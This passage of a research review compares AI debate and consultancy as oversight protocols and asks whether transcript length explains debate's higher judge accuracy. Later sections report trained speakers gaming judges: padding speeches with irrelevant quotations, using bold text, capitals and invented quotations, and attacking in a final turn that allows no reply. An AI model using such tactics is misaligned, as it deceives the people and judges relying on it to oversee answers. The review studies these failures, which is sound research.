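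The researchers kept arguments in the main experiments because people find them more natural to read, and did not run the quotation-only version with human judges. The word limits in the main test therefore control how much people read, but not how much of it comes from the story.

### Human judges at equal length

The main human test used the doubled limit for consultants, 47 new questions and best-of-16 sampling for every speaker. It produced 953 judgements. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

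Khan and colleagues ran each protocol in a static version, where the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, where the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in both (p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive). Accuracy in debate was the same whether or not the judge participated, so debate's advantage does not depend on judges being able to steer the discussion.

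About half of the judgements came from each protocol, so the 95% confidence interval for debate's ten-point lead is roughly five to 15 points if the judgements are independent. This result is much stronger evidence than Experiment 6 that debate remains ahead when both transcripts have the same word limit. It also agrees with the results of Michael and colleagues, whose human debates led to more accurate judgements than consultancies despite being slightly shorter.

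The mistakes mostly concerned evidence. Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which a judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per session. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debate mistakes, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations. They described the debate as confusing in 9% of debate mistakes and the consultancy as confusing in 1% of consultancy mistakes, so having two speakers seems to have made sessions slightly more confusing.

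Doubling the limit could still have lowered accuracy in consultancy by making consultants with the wrong answer more persuasive. The paper's text does not give the acceptance rates needed to estimate this effect, but the overall accuracy of 78% limits what they could be. If judges accepted 88% of correct consultants, the same as their accuracy in debate, they must have accepted 32% of incorrect ones. Assuming the longer turns multiplied the odds of acceptance equally for both, removing that effect could raise accuracy to 80% at most, eight points below debate. If judges instead accepted 95% of correct consultants and 39% of incorrect ones, the maximum is about 84%, still three or four points below debate.

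These estimates are too low if extra words help incorrect consultants more than correct ones. This is plausible because best-of-N sampling, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, increased the persuasiveness of incorrect consultants more than that of correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for correct answers, so optimization mainly improves their arguments for wrong ones. They did not test whether longer turns also help incorrect consultants more. Adding a group of consultants limited to 150 words to the main test would have shown how much the doubled limit matters.

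The result applies to judges who lack information the speakers have. In earlier trials without a hidden text, Khan and colleagues found that debate did not help Claude 2 judge arguments between GPT-4 debaters, and that GPT-4 usually did worse judging its own debates than answering the questions directly. Those models are now old, but a word limit might have a different effect in such tasks, where the judge can already see everything a longer argument could reveal.

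It is also unclear why debate does better than consultancy when word limits are equal. A debate judge reads a case for each answer plus rebuttals, while a consultancy judge reads one longer case. The second case may matter more than the rebuttals, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that double consultancy closes most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

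## Kenton et al. 2024 and Rahman et al. 2025: word limits set per turn

Khan and colleagues ran their main tests on stories the judge couldn't read, and allowed the consultant twice as many words as each debater. Kenton and colleagues told every speaker to stay within 150 words a turn. They tested debate and consultancy on nine kinds of question, and in most of them the judge had the same information as the speakers. Because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one, their debates could contain twice as much argument. Debate did better than consultancy on every task.

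### Nine tasks and four judges

The team took 128 questions for each task and gave the judge two answers to choose from, one of them correct. Three tasks are extractive, meaning the speakers read an article the judge can't see and may quote from it. These tasks use QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and GPQA (very hard science questions). For GPQA, the hidden article is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

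Five tasks are closed, meaning there is no article and the judge has the same information as the speakers. They use exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), school mathematics with solutions written as code (GSM8K), and GPQA questions without the explanations. The last task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that everyone can see.

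Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments in the main comparison. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, all now old. Every session lasted three rounds, and in a consultancy the judge asked a question after the first and second turns. Each test question had two consultancies, one arguing for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer.

The evidence that debate outperforms consultancy is good on the extractive and closed tasks but weaker on the image task. Kenton et al. write in their main text that consultancy is significantly worse than the other protocols on the image task, but in an appendix they exclude that task from the low p-values for debate against consultancy.

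### Words requested and words written

Kenton and colleagues put the 150-word limit in the prompt to guard against verbosity bias. Under this limit, a debate can contain up to 900 words of argument, as in Khan and colleagues' main test, but a consultancy can contain only 450, plus the judge's two questions. Before each argument, the speakers also wrote private reasoning that the judge never saw.

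Unlike Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues do not describe checking whether arguments stayed within the word limit, and they do not report how much the speakers wrote.

The examples in the paper are shorter than the prompt allowed. In a consultancy about when a computer program first beat a professional at Go, the consultant's three turns have roughly 85, 120 and 110 words, and the judge's questions add roughly 110. One opening argument from a BoolQ debate has about 80 words. If other sessions were similar, the speakers stayed well within the limit. Two examples are too few to show whether debates really had twice as much argument as consultancies.

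### What the extra text could do on extractive tasks

If a short paragraph with one quotation takes about 100 words, a full-length debate has room for nine passages and a consultancy for four or five. Seeing more of the article seems to help judges, since every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself and heard no speakers. Some of debate's lead on these tasks could therefore come from the additional evidence.

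A second speaker doesn't necessarily double the evidence, though. In the BoolQ debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, both debaters open with the same sentence from the article, which describes the common bile duct as the union of the cystic duct and another duct. One debater argues that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and the other argues that it makes them separate structures.

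### What it could do on closed tasks

The results on closed tasks do not follow the amount of text. Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer the questions alone, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was most accurate on closed tasks when it read no arguments, less accurate after debates of up to 900 words, and least accurate after consultancies of up to 450. A longer transcript could also help on these tasks, for example if a speaker supplies a calculation that the judge would have got wrong, but if the amount of text were what mattered, the judge should have been least accurate when it read no arguments.

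With this judge, one speaker's arguments lowered accuracy, and adding an opponent recovered part of the loss, presumably because the opponent argued for the other answer. Among the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after debates than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did better alone.

Doubling the consultant's word limit would probably not have eliminated the gap on closed tasks. In the open consultancies, these judges already seemed too trusting, so longer speeches might have lowered their accuracy further. Giving every speaker the same limit may therefore have helped consultancy on closed tasks and hurt it on extractive ones.

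Kenton and colleagues also read 24 closed-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, half from PrOntoQA and half from TruthfulQA. They attributed 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA mistakes to the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. Half of the TruthfulQA mistakes involved ambiguous questions. Only three of the 24 mistakes came from poor arguments by the debater with the correct answer, so higher word limits would not have helped much.

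Length may even have hurt the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. When the researchers added six worked examples to its prompt, it failed to give usable answers to debates on QuALITY, extractive GPQA and GSM8K. After reading some of the transcripts, they suspected that the input was too long for it. The main comparison used no worked examples, but a model that handles long inputs poorly is more likely to have trouble with a debate than with a consultancy half its length.

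The judges answered without reasoning first, which may have weakened any verbosity bias, as it did for GPT-4o in Soumik's test. Asking these judges to reason did not consistently improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Kenton and colleagues think weaker judges may have relied on their own reasoning instead of the speakers' better arguments.

### One turn against three

The researchers also ran both protocols with a single turn per speaker.

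| | One turn | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | up to 300 words | up to 900 words |
| Consultancy | up to 150 words | up to 450 words, plus two questions from the judge |

Cutting the number of turns from three to one had no significant effect on accuracy in either protocol. This allows a comparison of one-turn debates with three-turn consultancies, which have at least one and a half times as much text. If debate still had higher accuracy, more text could not be the reason.

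Kenton and colleagues do not compare one-turn debates with three-turn consultancies, and they chart the accuracies for each task without printing the numbers. Their other results suggest that debate would be more accurate, since three-turn debates beat three-turn consultancies and one-turn debates were not significantly less accurate than three-turn debates. But a drop in accuracy too small to be statistically significant could still remove much of debate's lead.

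If judges are right about 75% of the time and the one-turn and three-turn sessions are treated as separate samples, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is roughly six points for the three extractive tasks together, five for the five closed tasks together and 11 for any single task. The real margins should be smaller because both versions used the same questions, but the test could still miss a drop of a few points in the accuracy of one-turn debates.

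The same test also limits the likely effect of transcript length. Tripling a transcript is equivalent to doubling it about 1.6 times. If every doubling adds the same number of points, and tripling added at most six points on the extractive tasks, then doubling would add fewer than four. This estimate treats a second speaker's words like additional words from the same speakers. Having an opponent may add much more than that, but the extra points would not come from the transcript's length.

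Kenton and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding on QuALITY. This is true for debate, where Khan and colleagues saw no benefit from extra rounds, but they found that consultancy improved with more rounds. An improvement of a few points could have gone undetected in Kenton and colleagues' smaller sample, and weaker judges may also ask less useful questions.

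In the Go example, the additional turns seem to have helped. The consultant claimed a program had beaten a professional in 1996. The judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, asked for a source and the names of the program and the player, and the consultant named a program but no player. The judge asked again, got another evasive reply, and rejected the claim. The second and third turns contain about 230 words and almost no evidence, yet the judge cited the consultant's evasion as its reason for choosing the correct answer.

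### Choosing the most persuasive argument

In the main comparison, debate and consultancy also differed in how arguments were selected. For each debate turn, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four arguments and then picked the most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues describe this best-of-4 selection only for debaters, so the consultants apparently argued without it. If Gemini preferred longer arguments, the selection would have lengthened the debates.

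Selecting from several versions of an argument is unlikely to explain debate's lead, because accuracy did not fall substantially when debaters wrote only one. Selection did seem to raise a debater's Elo rating in a separate tournament of one-turn debates between five debaters. Padding could produce the same pattern, as could any other persuasive technique unrelated to the truth. We cannot tell which was responsible without the lengths of the arguments.

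GPT-3.5's rating was lower than Kenton and colleagues expected from its abilities. They suspect that the Gemini judges favoured arguments from their own family of models. A preference for longer arguments could also have lowered the rating if GPT-3.5 wrote less than the other models under the unenforced word limit.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with strong views on COVID-19 judge whether claims about the disease were true. The 121 claims came from a fact-checking dataset, and GPT-4o served as the debaters and the consultant. The speakers could cite web pages, some reliable and some not, while the judges saw only the arguments. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could comment or ask questions in each.

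Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Every judge answered before the session and again at the end.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
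| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

With 448 sessions for each protocol, the 95% confidence interval for debate's overall lead is about 4 to 16 points if the sessions are independent. The interval is probably wider, since each judge took part in several sessions. Judges were already 1.8 points more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies, so their accuracy improved by about eight points more with debate. The lead is statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges (p < 0.01 for both), but not among sceptics (p = 0.2).

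### How long these transcripts were

Rahman and colleagues gave speakers a word limit for each argument, but the prompts in the paper have a placeholder instead of the number. The paper includes four complete sessions with human judges. The approximate word counts for these sessions leave out the citations and the judges' comments.

| Session | Words per speaker per turn | Words of argument in total |
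|---|---|---|
| Consultancy on air conditioning | 165–180 | 510 |
| Consultancy on eye protection | 170–185 | 535 |
| Debate on men's and women's antibodies | 80–95 | 510 |
| Debate on antibodies after recovery | 70–90 | 475 |

In these sessions, the consultant wrote about twice as much per turn as each debater, so the total amount of argument was nearly the same in both formats. If the other sessions were similar, debate judges did not read more than consultancy judges, and the amount of text can't explain the ten-point lead. Four sessions chosen as illustrations are limited evidence that the others were similar. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so it may be possible to measure the length of every session.

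The paper gives little reason to assume that speakers strictly followed the word limits. The prompt also told them not to end with a paragraph beginning "In summary", but the consultant in the air-conditioning session did so in all three turns, and it may have ignored the word limits too.

That session also shows that word count may be a poor measure of how much evidence a transcript contains. More than half of the consultant's third turn repeats sentences from earlier turns almost word for word. The claim, which the dataset labels true, was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. The judge, a sceptic, began 75% confident that it was true and finished 100% confident that it was false. Rahman and colleagues chose the session to illustrate a judge moving to the wrong answer, so it is not typical.

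### Why consultancy judges did worse

If consultants did write twice as much per turn, their longer speeches may have made them more persuasive. Judges accepted about 84% of correct consultants and 63% of incorrect ones, according to the combined figures for each group. These judges were far too trusting, so more persuasive consultants would probably have lowered the judges' accuracy.

If the extra length multiplied the odds of acceptance equally for correct and incorrect consultants, removing its effect could raise consultancy's accuracy to 64% at most, six points below debate's.

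Debate's advantage came mainly from judges keeping correct answers. Mainstream judges corrected a wrong first answer in about 15.5% of sessions in both debate and consultancy, but they abandoned a correct first answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. Debate seems to have protected judges from a misleading speaker, presumably because an opponent was there to answer. If it had worked mainly by giving judges more information, it should also have helped them correct more of their mistakes.

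The choice of judges is a more serious problem for this study than length. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them to judge debates, for engaging thoughtfully and explaining their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. The two groups were similarly accurate before the sessions, which suggests that they knew about as much about the claims but is little evidence of how carefully they read the arguments. Comparing the same 51 people in both protocols would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

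### Model judges and climate claims

Tests with language models as judges avoid the selection problem, and in those too, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, was right in 70.7% of debates, 19 percentage points more than in consultancies. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues told it to answer as a person with a given background and beliefs, and gave the debaters the same description. The debaters' prompts also differed between these versions, so the persona may not account for the whole increase.

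Rahman and colleagues ran a further test on 184 climate claims, using only model judges. The judges were more accurate after hearing correct consultants and much less accurate after hearing incorrect ones, while accuracy in debates was more stable. About four in five of the claims are true, so a judge could score nearly 80% in debates by calling every claim true. Accuracy on these claims is therefore a poor measure of how well judges used the arguments, regardless of transcript length.

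## Arnesen et al. 2024: double consultancy as a length-matched baseline

Under the same limit per turn, a debate has twice as much text as an ordinary consultancy. It also includes a case for each answer and lets the speakers rebut each other. Doubling the consultant's limit removes only the difference in length, so the ten-point leads that Michael, Khan and their colleagues measured could come from the second case, the rebuttals or both.

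In double consultancy, the judge hears two consultants argue opposite sides without responding to each other. If the consultants have as many turns as debaters and the same limit per turn, the judge has as much to read as in a debate. The two formats then differ only in that debaters can read and answer each other's arguments.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with double consultancy, a length-matched baseline. The speakers were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The test used 433 hard QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge.

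### Separating text, sides and rebuttal

In the main debates, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. A single consultant also gave two speeches, and the judge could not ask questions. Arnesen and colleagues added an intermediate baseline, ensembled consultancy, in which the judge scored a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers averaged the two scores. They also trained models for one-turn debates.

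| Protocol | Speeches in each transcript | Both answers argued | Chance to rebut | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 2, in two separate transcripts | Yes | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 4 | Yes | No | 75% |
| Two-turn debate | 4 | Yes | Yes | 77% |
| One-turn debate | 2 | Yes | No | about the same as two-turn debate |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine percentage points in judge accuracy, but leads double consultancy by only two. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if the debate model, before preference training, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time. On easy questions, judges were right in 82.5% of debates and 82.2% of double consultancies. On the other questions, they were right in 65.7% and 62.0%. Weighting these results by the share of each kind of question gives a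 more precise figure for debate's lead over double consultancy, about 1.5 points, or one-sixth of its lead over single consultancy. The paper reports no significance test for this gap.

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore comes from giving the judge a case for each answer, rather than from rebuttal. But a second case also adds text, so double consultancy cannot show whether the judge benefits from the other side's arguments or just from reading more.

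One-turn debates help answer that. They contain two speeches, the same number as a two-turn single consultancy, yet judges were about as accurate with them as with two-turn debates. If speeches are about equally long in both protocols, debate still leads by roughly nine points when the judge reads the same amount. This comparison matches total length without changing the length of each turn, but the consultant still has twice as many words as each debater.

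Doubling the number of turns did not make judges more accurate in consultancy either. But this is weak evidence about the value of longer transcripts in general, because these small models often repeated themselves in their second speeches.

### What remains after matching

The remaining gap is not purely an effect of rebuttal, because Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to beat an opponent and consultants to persuade a judge who hears only one side. In double consultancy, they showed the judge two of these consultants together.

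Neither side can reply in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same format as in a one-turn double consultancy. Comparing the two therefore separates the effect of training from the effect of rebuttal. Before preference training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, every saved version of the debate model led to higher accuracy than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final version. Learning to debate therefore seems to have improved the opening speeches. Judges were no more accurate with two-turn debates than with one-turn debates, so there is little sign that rebuttals helped them.

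An earlier report from the same project, by the NYU Alignment Research Group, found no significant difference between one-turn debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). It did find that debate was more accurate than ensembled consultancy (p < 0.01), which suggests that judges benefit from seeing the two cases side by side. The report used older models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, and only one of its four debaters had undergone preference training.

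Stronger debaters might write more useful rebuttals. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, letting the solver reply to its critic helped when the judge was too weak to check the mathematics, but not with the standard judge. The reply also gave the weak judge more to read, so some of the benefit could come from the additional explanation.

### How the models trained

Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama on speeches from the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, then used a form of direct preference optimization. Whenever it was the target speaker's turn, the model wrote two versions of the speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, averaged if the version led to more than one ending. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring version. The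 researchers ran two rounds of this, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen et al. had trained to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence from 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts. Without that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right.

Both groups of speakers became more persuasive, but only the debaters made the judge more accurate.

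| | Debate | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before preference training | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after preference training | 67% | about 50% |
| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points (p < 10⁻⁶) | no clear change |

The win rates cannot be compared between columns because debaters competed against other versions of the debate model, while consultants only had to persuade the judge. Double and ensembled consultancy also showed no clear trend in accuracy as consultants improved.

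The paper plots accuracy at each stage of training but does not give the exact figures. If debate's four-point rise was centered on its 77% average, its accuracy went from roughly 75% to 79%. Double consultancy stayed near 75%, so debate's lead over it would have grown from almost nothing to about four points by the end of training. That would be over a third of debate's lead over single consultancy at that stage, a larger share than in the averages.

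The consultants became more persuasive after preference training, but the judge did not become more accurate. With accuracy near 68% throughout, the consultants' win rates imply that the judge accepted about 54% of correct consultants and 18% of incorrect ones before training, and about 68% and 32% afterwards. Both rates rose by 14 points, so the accuracy gained on correct consultants was lost on incorrect ones.

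### How a length preference rewards padding

When the judge's verdict is the training signal, a preference for longer text becomes a reward for writing more. In this study, the training target for a pair of debate speeches was

P(first version preferred) = logistic(7 × (*C*₁ − *C*₂))

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer after each version. Suppose two versions contain the same evidence, but one is padded, and the padding raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 65%. The target is then logistic(0.35), so training pushes the model to prefer the padded version 59% of the time. A decisive quotation that raised confidence by 20 points would produce a stronger push, to 80%. But the story may contain no such quotation, whereas a speaker can add padding to any speech, for either answer.

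Self-play does not remove this reward for length, because training compares two versions of a speech for the same side, and the longer version can still score higher. Both copies of the model then learn to write more, even if neither gains an advantage over the other.

Kenton and colleagues offer a reason such habits might spread quickly. When they trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while the mathematics differs from one question to the next.

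### Did the debaters write more?

Arnesen and colleagues do not report speech lengths. They prompt speakers to be concise without giving a word limit. However, the printed speeches often stop mid-sentence or even mid-word, so there was probably a token limit.

On one question, about what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend, the debaters' opening speeches have about 230 and 240 words before preference training and 215 and 240 afterwards. All four appear to be cut off. The debaters could hardly have learned to write longer speeches if they were already reaching the limit. At these lengths, a two-turn debate contains about 900 words, equal to the maximum in Khan and colleagues' main test.

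By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before preference training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer words, although this change was barely significant. In the fully trained consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first speech, even though the prompt asked for new material. Double consultancy therefore matches debate's number of speeches but not its amount of evidence, and some of debate's remaining lead may come from better quotation.

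But a model rewarded for quoting can pad its speeches with quotations that add little useful evidence. In the debate about the girlfriend, the two opening speeches have about 60 quoted words before preference training and about 220 afterwards. The trained debater arguing that the man wanted to marry her forever spends over 70 of these on a passage in which he loses his temper and kicks a broken lift. The passage has almost no bearing on the question about him, but the judge sees it marked as verified because the quotation is genuine.

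Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the speakers had learned habits that worked only on the judge used in training. Debaters' win rates with that judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had no such training. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. This suggests that debaters learned more broadly persuasive habits, but these could include padding if it persuaded both judges.

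In the earlier report, the NYU Alignment Research Group tested empty text more directly. It took speeches for wrong answers and added sentences at the beginning and end that restated the question and the debater's answer. This increased the untrained judge's error rate by ten percentage points, but the effect disappeared once the judge was trained on human verdicts. Repetition may persuade a judge for reasons other than length, but the result shows that training can remove at least one advantage of extra words.

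According to the same report, the original Llama 2 and Mixtral debaters were so verbose that they often ran out of tokens before reaching their main argument. Training on just 102 transcripts of human debates made them noticeably briefer. The human debaters had worked under strict character limits set by Michael and colleagues, so the models may have learned brevity from their transcripts.

### Length limits in later training

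Later training studies provide little information about how fast speeches grow. Kenton and colleagues do not report how long their critic's responses became in the early runs without a word limit. In the main runs, word limits applied to critiques and any replies to them, but not to the original solutions.

The solver's peak accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which is further evidence against the idea that debate works by giving judges more text. A model can still use other tricks when a word limit stops it from winning through length. At the 150-word limit, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. With a weakened judge, critics also invented quotations and wrote in capitals.

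Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw something similar with a limit of 768 tokens per turn. Their critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh language. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, although the solver kept improving. Wells and colleagues do not report whether speeches grew longer during training.

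Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitates training by choosing the most successful of many drafts. To check whether debate helps only because it uses more tokens, the researchers gave a solver without a critic enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but not on formal mathematical proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions. This control matches how much the models write, including private reasoning, but not how much the judge reads in each protocol.

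*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a way to match the evidence itself. The speakers reveal small parts of an image to the judge, as in Irving and colleagues' original experiment, and every protocol has the same budget for choosing those parts. A similar rule for hidden stories would give debaters and consultants the same total number of quoted words and limit their own words separately.

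## Two 2026 studies that removed part or all of the transcript

In two studies, Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research led tests of whether language model judges become less accurate when they have less to read. In one, they deleted every speech and showed the judge only the proposed answers. In the other, they also tried keeping a critic's first message and deleting the later speeches. Neither deletion reduced accuracy much, but the judges could see the whole problem, unlike the judges in the QuALITY experiments.

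### Judging the answers alone

Elasky and Nakasako published their first results in February 2026. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by the larger Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems from BigCodeBench+, which are graded automatically by running tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The speakers wrote and defended their own answers, so two speakers could both be right or both be wrong, and the judge could accept or reject both answers.

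In some debates, two proposers each wrote a solution and then argued about them. In others, one proposer defended a solution against a critic. Each kind of debate had a matching consultancy without interaction. With two rounds of speeches, a two-proposer debate and its consultancy have four speeches each, while a one-proposer debate has four and its consultancy has two.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which varied in four ways: two tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and speeches taken either from a single draft or from the best of four. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one, by 5.1 percentage points. In the eight two-proposer conditions, debate was less accurate in six and tied in two. In the eight one-proposer conditions, where debate had twice as many speeches as consultancy,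 it was less accurate in five, tied in two and more accurate in one, so the extra speeches did not generally help.

In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the answers did as well as or better than judges who also read speeches. On the programming problems they were more accurate than judges in either kind of debate (p < 0.001), and on the puzzles they matched the best protocol. Elasky and Nakasako conclude that the protocols improved on the judge's own attempts at the problems only because they showed the judge a stronger model's answer.

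### The same number of speeches, very different errors

Debate and consultancy differed most for the GPT-5 pair on programming problems with two proposers. A false positive here means the judge accepted a wrong answer.

| | Answers only | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 30% | 39% | 90% |
| Judge accuracy when both answers were wrong | not given | 62% | 11% |

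The four consultancy speeches raised the false-positive rate by 9 points, and the four debate speeches raised it by 60. The debate speeches may have been longer, since debaters have an opponent to answer, and Elasky and Nakasako's post gives no word limits or token counts. But if each word had the same effect in both formats, the debate speeches would have to be nearly seven times as long as the consultancy speeches to explain the difference. That is unlikely with the same number of speeches, so the content of the exchange probably mattered much more than its length.

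Double consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge reached from the answers alone, and two-proposer debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after debate were for the worse. If the rest were all improvements, the debate speeches lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident rivals answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That would explain why a judge accepts one of two wrong answers. But if the 90% counts each wrong answer separately, the judge must usually have accepted both, which better fits their preliminary finding that judges tend to call both answers correct. They later abandoned two-proposer debate because debaters scored only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other. The judge may therefore have read little criticism, but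 the same is true of double consultancy, so a lack of criticism doesn't explain why debate was so much worse.

Choosing among drafts of the speeches also changed which format did better. On the puzzles with one GPT-5 proposer, debate trailed consultancy by 72.6% to 78.0% when speakers used their only draft, but led by 80.1% to 75.0% when they used the best of four. The number of speeches was the same, although the chosen drafts may have been longer. If length alone had improved the judge's verdicts, the same selection should have helped consultancy too, unless it lengthened only the debates.

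### Wrong answers that may have been right

The 90% figure relies on the programming tests to decide which answers were wrong. Elasky and colleagues later blamed the high rate on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. The original post describes the problems as a cleaned version of the BigCodeBench benchmark, while the later paper describes them as the original version. A fuller review of the original benchmark found at least one flaw in 646 of its 1,140 problems.

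In one problem, the series of dates had to include both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters' solutions produced ten. The judge sensibly accepted them, but both solutions failed the test, so the verdict counted as an error.

Faulty tests also affect judges who see only the answers, so they can explain the gap only if debate made the judge better at recognizing correct solutions that the tests had wrongly rejected. This may have happened, but even if half of the answers marked wrong were right and the judge accepted all of those, it must still have accepted 80% of the answers that were actually wrong. Faulty programming tests also cannot explain the results on the puzzles, where removing the speeches did no harm either.

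### Keeping only the critic's first message

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with one proposer. In debate, a critic reads the proposed answer, decides whether to agree with it, and gives reasons in an opening message. The proposer and the critic then write two speeches each. In consultancy, the proposer writes two speeches defending the answer, without a critic. The judge decides whether the answer is correct.

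The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version of ARC-AGI), and about 740 olympiad mathematics problems. The scores are macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct (precision) with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for rejecting incorrect answers.

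| Task | Speakers / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
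| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

For the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairs, dropping all four later speeches changed the score by less than two points out of 100. The later speeches changed only one of 120 verdicts for Gemini, seven of 119 for Claude, and 36 of 976 for the larger Qwen pair on programming. They had more effect on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 of its programming verdicts towards acceptance and 28 towards rejection without improving its score.

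In mathematics, all three judges did worse after a consultancy than when shown the answer without any speeches. For gpt-oss, debate led consultancy by more than six points but was no better than the answer alone. Comparing debate only with consultancy would make debate look helpful in this case, when its main advantage was avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence.

### How the speeches changed what judges accepted

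Elasky and colleagues report error counts that show how this happens. Dividing these counts by the numbers of correct and incorrect answers gives approximate acceptance rates for two of the pairs.

| What the judge saw | Opus: correct answers accepted | Opus: wrong answers accepted | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, programming: correct accepted | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, programming: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
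| Answer only | 65% | 40% | 94% | 65% |
| Consultancy | 96% | 70% | 95% | 61% |
| Answer and critic's opening | 99% | 49% | 95% | 30% |
| Full debate | 99% | 47% | 95% | 33% |

For Opus, consultancy raised the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers by about 30 points each, the pattern described earlier for speeches that persuade a judge regardless of merit. The judge's plain accuracy still rose by 6.7 points, because about 60% of the answers were correct, but its macro-F1 did not improve. Consultancy had little effect on Qwen's programming verdicts. Adding the critic's opening to the answer halved the share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted. With the same addition, Opus accepted nearly all the correct answers, and its false positives rose much less than under consultancy.

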